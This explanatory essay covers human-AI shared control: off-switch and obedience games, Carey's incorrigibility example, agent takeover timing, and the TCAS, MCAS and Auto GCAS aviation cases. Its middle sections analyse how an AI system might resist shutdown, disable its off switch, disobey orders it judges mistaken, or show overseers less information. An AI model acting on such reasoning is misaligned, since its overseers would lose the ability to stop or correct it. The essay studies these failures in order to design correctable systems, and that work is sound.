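Policy shaping's main advantage was that it rarely did harm. Across eight combinations of game and teacher, its worst score was −0.01, about the same as learning without a teacher, while one rival method scored as low as −2.87. The rival methods had settings that designers must tune to both the game and the teacher, and these methods had almost no effect in a larger version of Frogger. Policy shaping still helped there, because *C* describes only the teacher.

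Overestimating *C* sped up learning in these games. With a true reliability of 0.8, an agent that assumed 1.0 learned faster than one that assumed 0.8, and an agent that assumed 0.55 learned little from the labels. Overestimating probably helped because the teacher labelled so many actions that correct labels soon outnumbered wrong ones. Griffith and colleagues warn that an overestimate can leave the agent with a worse strategy when labels are scarce. They didn't work out how to estimate *C* during learning, and didn't test the method with people. *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018) tested an agent with people who told it aloud what to do, and found that this could work better than policy shaping.

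### Correcting a pilot as little as possible

In shared autonomy, a person and a machine control something together throughout, whereas an agent that learns from labels may eventually act alone. They often share control because the person knows something the machine can't observe. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) studied this in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* using Lunar Lander, a game in which a pilot must land a spacecraft between two flags. The pilot can see the flags but the software can't, so it must infer the landing site from the pilot's commands.

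The software estimates the value of every available action, taking the pilot's command into account. It discards actions that are much worse than the best one, then takes the remaining action closest to the pilot's command. A tolerance *α* between 0 and 1 sets the cutoff. If values are measured upwards from the worst action, the software keeps an action when its value is at least (1 − *α*) times that of the best.

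Lunar Lander has six actions, and the values here are invented.

| Action | Value |
|---|---|
| No steering, engine on | 10 |
| Left, engine on | 9 |
| Right, engine on | 6 |
| Left, engine off | 3 |
| No steering, engine off | 2 |
| Right, engine off | 0 |

The pilot steers left with the engine off. With *α* at 0.3, the software considers only the two actions worth at least 7, and "left, engine on" is the closer of these to the command. It therefore fires the engine but keeps the pilot's steering, even though this action is worth one point less than the best one. With *α* at 0, it would also cancel the steering. With *α* at 0.8, it would carry out the pilot's command unchanged.

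The software could drop this compromise and always take the best action, but pilots steer by watching what their commands do, and their commands get worse if the software keeps ignoring them. The software then loses its only source of information about the landing site.

With the software's help, a simulated pilot with slow reactions landed successfully in 29% of games, up from 15% alone, and crashed in 19%, down from 75%. The software alone landed successfully in 3% of games. Twelve people then played an easier version, and all of them landed more often and crashed less often with help. Together, the people and the software landed more often than the software did alone, but they also crashed more often, presumably because the software alone had no information about where to land and seldom attempted it. Four more people flew a real drone, which they had to land on a pad with its camera facing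 an object that only the pilot knew. They tended to turn the camera first and then let the software land the drone.

As with *C*, the right tolerance depended on the pilot. The best value was about 0.5 for simulated pilots that were slow or made random slips. It was 0 for another simulated pilot, which only pushed the craft sideways towards the site and left the rest to the software. Software trained with this pilot landed the craft in 46% of games, while software trained with the slow pilot never landed it in 100 attempts.

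Later systems have tried to learn more about the person. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) trains the assisting software in simulation, using a simulated pilot that stays close to recorded human behaviour, and then uses the software on real robots for delicate handling. *SAPS* (2026) blends a person's remote control with a large robot model already trained by others. *SAFe-Copilot* (2025) chooses between the driver's whole plan and the car's, using indicators of confidence for each. Its designers built 40 driving scenes in which the human plan was either correct or incorrect, a fair first test that covers only the mistakes they thought of.

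A trial with clinicians shows that it also matters which part of a task the machine controls. In *Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions*, Fischer, Robertshaw and colleagues (2026) asked 11 clinicians and two medical students to steer a guidewire through a 3D-printed model of a patient's blood vessels, as a doctor would to reach a clot in the brain. An AI system trained only in simulation reached the target in 81% of simulated attempts but 23% of those in the physical model.

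| Who controlled the wire | Success rate |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 23% |
| AI pushed it forward, clinician rotated it | 38% |
| AI rotated it, clinician pushed it forward | 92–97% |
| Clinician handed over to the AI at will | 97% |
| Clinician through the robot, no AI | 95% |
| Clinician by hand | 100% |

When the AI pushed the wire, it sometimes trapped it in a wrong branch, and the clinician couldn't pull it back because they could only rotate it. If the AI rotated the wire instead, the clinician could wait until the tip pointed the right way before pushing. Control of forward movement therefore worked like approval, since the wire advanced only when the clinician pushed it.

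The clinicians clearly made up for the weaknesses of the AI system, but the trial provides little evidence that the AI helped them. They did about as well using the robot without AI, and none of the shared modes was significantly faster or led to significantly fewer wrong turns. Working by hand took less than half as long as using the robot.

### The value of a veto

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would have reason to let a person stop it. A machine built to pursue a fixed goal may have reason to disable its off switch, since it can't reach the goal once it is off. The paper's solution is to make the machine uncertain about what the person wants.

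"The Off-Switch Game" models a robot that is considering one action. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person either allows it or switches the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person. The person knows how good the action is, but the robot has only an estimate.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability *p* and −10 otherwise, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot acts alone, its expected value is 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 20*p* − 10. If it waits for the decision of a person who never errs, only good actions go ahead, so its expected value is 10*p*. Waiting is better by 10(1 − *p*), which is positive unless the robot is certain the action is good. Even a robot that is 99% sure gains a little by waiting, because the person will stop it only when stopping is best. It therefore needs no separate rule telling it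 to accept shutdown. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the same result for any belief that leaves some chance of the action being good and some chance of its being bad.

People do err, of course. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool and point out that it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. Let *e* be the probability that the person misjudges the action. Good actions now go ahead with probability 1 − *e* and bad ones with probability *e*, so waiting is worth

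10*p*(1 − *e*) − 10(1 − *p*)*e* = 10*p* − 10*e*.

When *p* is at least one half, this beats 20*p* − 10 exactly when *e* is below 1 − *p*. Since 1 − *p* is the robot's own error rate if it acts, the robot should defer when the person errs less often than it does. The operator's net gain, as calculated earlier, is positive under the same condition. When *p* is below one half, the robot's alternative is to switch itself off, and it should defer when *e* is below *p*.

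| Probability that the action is good | Act alone | Wait for a person who never errs | Wait for one who errs 10% of the time | Wait for one who errs 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 6.9 |

Waiting for a person who errs 10% of the time helps when the robot is 80% sure, makes no difference when it is 90% sure, and does harm when it is 99% sure.

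The threshold for deferring changes when some mistakes are more serious than others. If a bad action loses 100 instead of 10, a robot that is 95% sure can expect to gain 4.5 by acting alone and about 8 by waiting for the person who errs 10% of the time. It should defer to anyone who errs less than about 34% of the time, even though it errs only 5% of the time itself. If it compared only the two error rates, it would act alone and do worse.

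Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving model of human error, in which people err mostly when little is at stake. In this model, someone who misjudges a ±10 action 10% of the time would misjudge a ±1 action about 45% of the time. If the robot's uncertainty follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the gain from waiting is

"The Off-Switch Game" (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) models a robot that can take an action, switch itself off, or let a person decide whether the action goes ahead. Suppose the robot's belief about the action's value to the person is normally distributed with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The expected gain from letting the person decide, compared with the robot's best choice on its own, is then *σ*² × (how strongly the person's choice responds to the action's value, on average) − |*μ*| × (the chance that the person reverses the robot's best guess).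 The robot does better by deferring when this quantity is positive.

The first term is what the robot gains because the person presses the off switch for a reason, and the second is what it would lose if the switch were triggered at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics.

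The robot does best when its uncertainty matches the evidence. An overconfident robot is hard to correct, while an underconfident one keeps asking about things it could have settled itself, or can't tell which action to propose. The result also requires the person to be the robot's only source of information, which *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists as a third condition on deference, after well-calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational person. If the robot can learn about the action in some other way, it might do better to disable the switch, find out, and then decide.

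### Obeying orders or inferring preferences

The person in the off-switch game can only say yes or no. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) lets the person order a particular action, which the robot may carry out or replace with another. The person knows what they want but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot doesn't know, but it can learn from the orders it has received.

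Suppose someone has ordered coffee from a kitchen robot on 20 mornings and presses the button for tea on the next. An obedient robot makes tea. A robot that infers preferences may treat the press as a slip and make coffee. If people's slips are random and their tastes don't change, the robot that infers preferences will do better on average, because it uses all 21 orders rather than only the latest.

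Milli and colleagues prove that, with a correct model of the person, a robot that acts on its best estimate of their preferences never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and it does better unless the person's orders are always the best ones. In simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were actually best. When the person erred more often, the robot eventually gained more by disobeying, but it took longer to learn because each order gave it less information about the person's preferences.

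The robot's advantage over one that always obeys depends on its model of the person. The coffee drinker may have stopped liking coffee, and a robot that assumes fixed tastes will be slow to notice. Milli and colleagues examine a different fault, in which the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. A car might compare routes only by time and cost, while its passenger gets sick on winding roads. If the passenger orders a straighter route that is slower and more expensive, no preference in the car's model can explain the order, so the car treats it as a mistake. In the simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than if they had always obeyed.

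Extra features caused much less trouble than missing ones. A robot that also considered irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary at first but still ended up with an advantage. This gives designers a reason to prefer a model with too many features over one with too few.

The robot can also test its model before relying on it. Milli and colleagues have it obey the first ten orders whatever its model recommends. For each order, it infers the person's preferences from that order alone and checks whether they would lead it to the same action. A robot that picks the preferences under which the order is most probable should nearly always agree with the order, provided its model can explain it at all. If the robot often disagrees, its model is probably missing something, and it goes on obeying. In simulations, this check improved the results of robots whose models were missing features and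 did not worsen the others' results in the long run. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should "err on the side of obedience" until models of people improve.

### When the machine's own estimate is wrong

In all these models, the machine uses its own estimates to decide whether to defer. Suppose an action is worth 10 if it is good, −10 if it is bad, and 0 if a person blocks it. The action has a 60% chance of being good and the person errs 10% of the time, but a fault makes the machine estimate the chance at 99%. The machine calculates that acting alone is worth 9.8 and waiting for the person is worth 8.9, so it acts. In fact, acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 5, so the same fault that makes human intervention valuable also leads the machine to reject it.

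*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) illustrates this objection with an example. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a machine learns what a person wants while trying to help them. In the example, the machine can choose a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which value the risky action has and gives advice. There is a 10% chance that the machine has a programming error that flips a sign, so that it scores the −50 outcome as +54.

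The faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the person advises. The result is disastrous 5% of the time, which lowers the average score by 2.5 points. No outcome is worth more than 2 points, so no advice can make the machine worth running. Giving the person a shutdown command doesn't help if the machine weighs it like any other advice, because the machine calculates that shutting down would lose 54 points.

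Carey then makes one change, hard-coding the machine to shut down on command. The person can now order the safe action and shut the machine down if it disobeys. This strategy is worth 1 in the 90% of cases where the software is sound and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9.

The repair fails if the machine can avoid situations in which the command works. Carey considers rewarding the machine for accepting shutdown. If the reward is too large, even a faultless machine will shut itself down to collect it. If the reward exactly matches what the machine would have received by continuing, the machine is indifferent between the two, and any trivial benefit from avoiding the switch, such as reusing the switch's parts, is enough to make the machine avoid it.

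Carey also doubts that the test Milli and colleagues proposed would catch every fault. A machine's software might record two different actions, one good and one bad, as the same action. Whenever the person orders the good action, the order perfectly matches what the machine's model predicted, so the machine passes the test and then carries out the bad action. If the good action is shutting down, the machine will never obey an order to shut down.

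Carey concludes that shutdown should not depend on the machine's own estimate of whether shutdown is a good idea. A small, separate module should detect the shutdown command and override everything else. Its code should be simple enough for engineers to verify, and the rest of the machine should have no incentive to remove or bypass it. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't show how to build one.

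The same problem can arise in ordinary control systems. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) studies automation that helps a pilot fly, within limits that depend on how the flight is going. If the system calculates those limits from the flight path it is influencing, unsafe assistance moves the limits as well as the aircraft. The paper proposes calculating the limits from a baseline without the assistance. This kept them in place in simulations of an F-16 with four kinds of severely unsafe assistance.

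A machine that obeys unconditionally would obey the toddler's override and every other harmful one. The case for unconditional obedience is much stronger for a stop command than for orders in general. In Carey's example, a mistaken shutdown loses the 1 point that the safe action would have earned, while a mistaken refusal can lose 50. Where stopping is dangerous, as it would be for an aircraft in flight, the module would have to trigger something safer than switching off, and engineers would find this response much harder to verify. A machine that works over many steps could also gradually weaken human control or create other agents that don't accept shutdown, so *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) limits both in its definition of a correctable agent.

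### When each side knows something different

The person in the off-switch game knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that even a faultless AI system helping a perfectly rational person should sometimes act without asking.

In the main example, a person wants to delete some files, and an AI system has obtained code to do it. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI system knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

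| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the AI system always asks, the person learns nothing about the code from being asked. Running the code yields an average of −1 for a person with version 1.0, who should refuse, and +2 for a person with version 2.0, who should agree. The expected result is +1. If the AI system instead runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code, the person gives the same answers, but the expected result rises to 7/4. This is because old-version code now runs on old computers, where it works, as well as on new ones, where it does little harm.

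Garber and colleagues prove that if either the person or the machine knows everything the other knows, that one can make every decision without loss. They also show that when the person learns more, the best policy can be for the machine to defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, letting the person see the full version number instead of only its first digit raises the best expected result from 1 to 4/3, but only if the machine stops asking about one of the two kinds of code. Letting the two exchange a few messages can have the same effect.

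If the machine can pass on everything it has observed, the person can always decide. In the file example, the AI system only has to report which kind of code it has. The person then runs the code in the two cases where it works, for an expected result of +2, which is better than either arrangement without messages. When what the machine has observed fits into a short message, the designer should have it send that message and wait for the person to decide. But much of what a real machine observes won't fit, or the person won't have time to take it in.

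Garber and colleagues show that a person who doesn't consider why the machine is asking may make worse decisions with more information. This could give the machine a reason to show them less.

These games have no penalty for asking a person, but questions take time. If asking subtracts 1 point in the earlier ±10 example, a robot that is 80% sure should ask only if the person errs less than 10% of the time, down from 20%. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) includes penalties for both asking and the person's effort in checking. In one of its examples, a machine that asks every time lowers the joint payoff, because the person can no longer tell the doubtful proposals from the good ones and may block both. *The Oversight Game* (2025) covers tasks with many steps. At each step, the machine either acts or asks, and the person either trusts it or checks.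 The machine learns from rewards when to ask, so it doesn't need built-in uncertainty about what the person wants.

### Taking back control and returning it

A person supervising an agent on a long task has to decide when to take over, how carefully to check the work, and when to hand the task back. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) study these decisions for agents such as those that write software. They start by observing that an agent's errors can cluster. For example, a coding agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file, then be misled by the result when it makes its next diagnosis.

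Their model gives the agent a baseline rate of incidents and adds something for each past incident, which fades with time:

**Current incident rate = baseline rate + what remains of the effect of each past incident**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has a baseline rate of 0.5 incidents per hour, and that each incident raises the rate by 2 per hour, an increase that then halves every 15 minutes. Just after one incident, the rate is 2.5 per hour. If nothing else goes wrong, it falls to 1.5 after 15 minutes and to about 0.6 after an hour. A second incident straight after the first would raise it to 4.5. The time for a human to take over is therefore soon after a cluster of incidents, and the case for handing control back grows with each minute that passes without another.

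Records of real agents give this some support. Yan and colleagues fitted models to sessions of coding agents from five software projects and tested them on 78 held-out sessions containing 52 incidents. A model that took account of past incidents predicted new ones better than one that did not. The same was true of a second set of records, from agents given tasks with conflicting goals. The analysis is exploratory, and although it shows that incidents help predict further incidents, it does not show that human checking stops one incident from leading to another, which the formal model assumes.

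They then trained a program to make the supervisor's decisions in a simulated project. Its score combined the quality of the work with penalties for human time, checking, risk and each handover. Higher scores are better, and all of them are negative because the penalties outweigh the benefits in this simulation.

| How control was shared | AI in control at the start | Human in control at the start |
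|---|---|---|
| Program switches, using the timing of past incidents | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Program switches without that timing | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| AI throughout | −98.1 | |
| Human throughout | | −96.0 |

Switching control beat leaving either side in charge, but it beat a human who never handed over only when the program used the timing of past incidents. Without the timing, the program still had the number of incidents but not how recent they were, and when the human started in control, it did worse than if the human had kept control.

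The right amount of human control varied widely with the assumptions. When the AI began in control, the human's share of the time was 0.9% if incidents triggered few others, 46% at the standard setting and 74% if they triggered many. When the penalty for using human time rose from 25% below the standard setting to 25% above it, the share fell from 76% to 14%. A higher penalty for each handover made the program leave control with whoever had it at the start. To use the model, a supervisor would need good estimates of all these quantities for their own agents, which the records don't yet supply.

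The handover charge is also the only term in the model that could account for the time a person needs to build situation awareness. The model assumes that the supervisor learns of every incident immediately. In practice, some errors surface much later, and more can build up before anyone takes over. Yan and colleagues say this may make steady supervision more valuable than waiting for trouble. The model also does not cover emergencies. The supervisor sets how likely a handover is in the next moment, not exactly when it happens, so an incident that demands an immediate override needs a separate rule.

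## The 2002 Überlingen collision and when pilots must obey the machine

When two airliners are about to collide, their pilots have seconds to react. Aviation rules require them to follow the collision-avoidance computer, even if an air traffic controller has just ordered the opposite. This requirement became explicit after two aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002, killing all 71 people on board.

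### How TCAS coordinates two aircraft

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a computer on board each aircraft that works independently of controllers on the ground. It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German air accident bureau's account of the collision, explains that TCAS works out distance from the time a reply takes and bearing from a directional antenna. Every second, it recalculates the time until the two aircraft are closest. Aircraft 7 nautical miles apart and closing at 710 knots, for example, have about 35 seconds.

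At cruising altitude, TCAS alerts the crew to the other aircraft about 48 seconds before their closest approach. If the two are still going to pass too close at about 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. The two computers coordinate by radio so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. TCAS is low on the scale of automation because the pilots have to fly the manoeuvre themselves. Its design assumes that they begin within five seconds and reach a climb or descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute.

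A pilot who responds this way will have climbed or descended about 700 feet by the time the aircraft cross. If both aircraft start level at the same altitude, their vertical separation when they cross depends on what both crews do.

| First crew (advised to climb) | Second crew (advised to descend) | Vertical gap when they cross |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs | Descends | About 1,400 feet |
| Stays level | Descends | About 700 feet |
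| Descends | Descends | None |

A crew that ignores its advisory halves the vertical separation that the advisories are meant to create, and one that does the opposite eliminates it, because both aircraft then move in the same direction. TCAS can respond by instructing a crew to climb or descend faster. The version on both aircraft at Überlingen could also reverse the two advisories, but only if one aircraft had already moved more than 100 feet past the other in the new direction. The two aircraft descended at almost the same altitude, so this condition was never met.

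### The last two minutes

A Tupolev Tu-154 was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet on a dark night, on paths that crossed at right angles. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both.

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 128 | An alarm alerts a controller in Karlsruhe, who tries to phone Zurich |
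| 103 | Last moment at which a normal descent would keep the aircraft properly separated |
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to traffic |
| 43 | The Zurich controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | The Tupolev starts down; TCAS advises it to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 22 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller doesn't hear |
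| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction at once. "It says 'climb'," said the copilot. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down, and the copilot asked, "Descend?" The controller's second instruction cut the conversation short. The copilot, who had no official role on this flight, spoke up again when TCAS called for a faster climb, but nobody followed up.

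The crew couldn't settle the question by looking outside. They had seen the Boeing's lights, but at night and at that height they had nothing to judge its altitude or path against. The controller also told them the Boeing was ahead to their right when it was to their left.

The commander's decision to keep descending was a harmful but understandable override. The BFU thinks the crew would probably have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first, which he did only seven seconds before the advisory. It also concludes that his instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The Boeing would then have stayed level while the Tupolev passed below it. Either the controller's instruction or the TCAS advisories could have prevented the collision, but they conflicted.

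### Why the controller was late

The controller was doing several people's work. His colleague had gone to rest at about 21:15 UTC, 20 minutes before the collision, under an informal arrangement that managers had tolerated for years. The controller then had to guide a delayed Airbus towards Friedrichshafen, which required a second workstation with its own radio frequency and a map at a different scale.

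Technicians were working on the control centre's systems that night. They had switched the radar to a fallback mode that removed the visual collision warning, and the controller didn't know it was gone. The warning would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision, early enough for a simple instruction to prevent it. The technicians had also switched off the main telephone lines, and the backup line was faulty, so the controller's attempts to call Friedrichshafen about the Airbus took up time he needed for the other two aircraft.

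The same telephone failure blocked outside help. The Karlsruhe controller tried 11 times to call Zurich. The main lines came back 55 seconds before the collision, but the Zurich controller did not answer, probably because nobody had told him the lines were working. An audible alarm sounded in the Zurich control room 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody there heard it.

Once the controller saw the Tupolev start to descend, he considered the conflict solved and turned back to the Airbus. Even if he had kept watching, his radar, which refreshed only every 12 seconds, would not have clearly shown the Boeing's descent until 8 seconds before the collision. No automatic link sent him the TCAS advisories. The Boeing's pilot was alone at the controls when the advisory came, and by the time the Boeing's crew could report it, the Airbus crew was calling on the other frequency.

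### Manuals that pointed both ways

The Tupolev's operating manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory. But it also described air traffic control as the main protection against collisions and TCAS as an additional aid, and it listed the response to "climb" as a recommendation. A pilot could reasonably have read the manual as giving the controller priority over TCAS.

Other documents gave pilots little better guidance. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which could mean either that it takes over when control has failed or that it ranks below control. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, had warned against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory, but in an annex that dealt mainly with technical specifications. Its procedures for pilots let them use their "best judgement and full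 authority" in resolving a conflict.

Training did not make up for this. The Tupolev's pilots had passed a TCAS course, but their airline had no simulator to practise in. Russia did not require TCAS on domestic flights, and the airline had no record of its pilots ever receiving a real advisory. The Boeing's pilots had practised in a simulator, the captain again less than a week before the accident, and he began the descent within about two seconds of the advisory.

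### An earlier warning over Japan

The same conflict had nearly destroyed two airliners 17 months earlier. On 31 January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft, a climbing Boeing 747 and a DC-10, were converging near the city of Yaizu. A trainee controller noticed the danger when they were about 10 miles apart. He meant to tell the DC-10 to descend but used the 747's flight number. TCAS advised the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend, so his instruction would have matched its advice if he had named the right flight.

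*Near collision over Yaizu* (2022), an ACAS II Bulletin from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, explains why the 747's captain followed the controller. He could see the DC-10's vapour trail and judged that descending would work, and he believed the controller had taken all the traffic into account. Both aircraft descended in excellent visibility until their pilots manoeuvred violently at the last second. They passed 130 feet apart according to the bulletin, or 33 feet according to Fullbrook (2002). About 100 people on the 747 were injured, nine seriously. Investigators calculated that if the 747's crew had obeyed TCAS, their aircraft would have been at about 37,800 feet when the two crossed, well above the DC-10.

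The danger of manoeuvring against TCAS warnings was public knowledge before Überlingen. The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001) describes an interim finding from June 2001 that doing so had contributed to the near-collision. The investigators recommended a study of how pilots react to such warnings. They did not ask for international rules that put TCAS ahead of controllers until after the Überlingen collision.

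### The rule and its exceptions

In October 2002 the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS whatever a controller says before, during or after the advisory. ICAO changed its rules in November 2003, according to Tokyo Weekender's *On this Day in Japan*. Requiring pilots to follow TCAS departs from the usual principle that people should have authority over automation. The BFU accepted that pilots should generally make the final decision, but argued that in this emergency a pilot has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

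A rule that always put the controller first would also settle the argument in the Tupolev's cockpit, but it would not coordinate the two aircraft, because a controller may speak to only one of them. At Überlingen the Boeing's crew had received no instruction to change altitude, so they would have followed TCAS under either rule. Putting TCAS first coordinates the aircraft whether the controller speaks to both crews, one or neither.

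Controllers must also defer to the advisory. Once a pilot reports following one, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports returning to the earlier instructions. ICAO already had this procedure in 2002, but it depended on a spoken report that could come too late or go unheard, so the BFU also asked ICAO to develop an automatic link to send advisories to controllers.

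Pilots may refuse an advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft. OPSGROUP, an organisation for people who run international flights, gives terrain and a stall as examples. TCAS cannot detect many such dangers, though it measures height above the ground and stops advising descents when the aircraft is low. Pilots may no longer disregard an advisory because they can see the other aircraft. Several manuals allowed this before Überlingen once pilots had identified the traffic, but the captain over Japan could see the DC-10 and still misjudged it. Even a pilot with a good reason not to follow an advisory should avoid manoeuvring in the opposite direction, since the other crew may be relying on the advisory.

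### How often pilots comply

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used radar records from the busiest part of European airspace to check whether pilots obey resolution advisories. The records covered 12 months and more than nine million flight hours. They contained 1,256 first advisories, about one for every 7,000 hours, and the study assessed the 1,176 that lasted at least eight seconds.

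Drozdowski and Michalski, in *Assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RA*, report that pilots followed only 38% of resolution advisories, and that in 58% of cases they either did not follow the advisory or flew the opposite way. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the international federations of pilots and controllers, gives a figure of 34% for manoeuvres in the opposite direction.

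These figures probably make pilots look worse than they are. The strictest test checked whether an aircraft had reached the required rate eight seconds after the advisory. A pilot in level flight who takes the permitted five seconds to react needs another 3.1 seconds to reach 1,500 feet per minute, and so narrowly fails. A pilot who was climbing when TCAS advised a descent needs longer, and may still be climbing at the eight-second mark. The radar also updated only every four seconds, so the study could not time each advisory exactly.

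Results improved markedly at 12 seconds, but pilots still flew almost a third of advisories incorrectly. Many responses also failed under Michalski and Drozdowski's second method, which allowed for reaction time and gradual acceleration, so measurement timing does not explain all the errors. FlightGlobal reports that compliance with orders to climb or descend never exceeded 30%, regardless of how long the orders lasted, and that opposite reactions reached 22%.

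In 84% of the encounters only one aircraft received an advisory, so a pilot who did not comply could not defeat another crew's matching manoeuvre, as the Tupolev's crew did. But Michalski and Drozdowski found that aircraft passed farther apart vertically when pilots complied than when they did not. Airline pilots generally did better than cargo, military and business pilots. The study did not examine why pilots failed to comply, though they get little practice at an event that comes once in thousands of hours.

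The rule gives the machine's advisory priority, but a person still has to carry it out. Airbus offers a function that lets the autopilot fly the advisory while the crew supervises and can disconnect it, which should help pilots who react slowly or pull too gently. Another function reduces the number of advisories in crowded airspace, which should leave pilots with fewer warnings that they are tempted to dismiss.

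### The 737 MAX software

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show what can happen when an unreliable machine has priority over pilots. The aircraft's larger engines sat farther forward than those of earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS, which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal tail when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

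On 29 October 2018, the sensor in use on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down. The captain raised it with the switches on his control wheel, and five seconds after he let go, MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing 189 people.

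The pilots could override MCAS by cutting power to the motor that moved the tail. A different crew had done this on the same aircraft the day before and landed safely. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the crew of flight 610 had to recognise the fault from its effects while other false warnings sounded.

After the crash, Boeing told pilots about the cutoff switches, but this did not prevent another crash. On 10 March 2019, a false sensor reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The crew cut power to the motor that moves the tail, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail with the manual wheel. They restored power, apparently to use the motor themselves, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

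### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force has given software more direct control than MCAS had, with much better results. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service on F-16 fighters in 2014. Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they lose their bearings, concentrate on a target for too long, or pass out in a hard turn and can't respond to a warning.

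Auto GCAS continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began an emergency recovery, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up hard, and then returns control to the pilot. The pilot can cancel the manoeuvre with a switch on the control stick.

Its designers ranked their goals in an unusual order: first do no harm, then stay out of the pilot's way, and only then prevent collisions. It therefore waits until almost the last moment, when nearly any pilot aware of the danger would already have pulled up. This keeps unwanted interventions rare, which matters because pilots tend to switch off safety systems that annoy them.

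In May 2016, a student pilot blacked out in a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 dived with its afterburner on. His instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover, but Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up before he could. By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. Some of the conscious pilots might have recovered without it, but the student almost certainly would not have.

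### When the machine should have priority

Forbidding overrides prevents harmful ones, but it also stops people from correcting the machine's errors, so both halves of the earlier formula for an operator's net gain fall to zero. The ban is worthwhile only if the machine is rarely wrong in the situations the ban covers, or if its errors do much less damage than people's would. Five conditions make this likely for TCAS, and the other two systems meet them to different degrees.

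| Condition | TCAS | Auto GCAS | Original MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | Climb or descend to avoid an aircraft | Pull up to avoid the ground | Lower the nose, with no limit on repeats |
| Better and fresher data than the person has | Distance and altitude, updated every second | Flight path and terrain map | One sensor, while the crew had other instruments |
| No time for discussion | About 35 seconds | A second or two | Little in a real stall, but there was none |
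| Need for coordination | Two crews must move in opposite directions | None | None |
| Tested reliability | Long service, with a known weakness in reversals | Years of flight tests before service | No test of a failed sensor with all its alarms |

A narrow task matters because the machine can do it without information about the rest of the flight. TCAS uses the positions and movements of two aircraft, and the exceptions for terrain and stalls cover much of what it can't detect. A narrow task also limits the damage from a false alarm. An unnecessary TCAS advisory usually changes the aircraft's altitude by a few hundred feet, and an unnecessary Auto GCAS recovery takes a few seconds.

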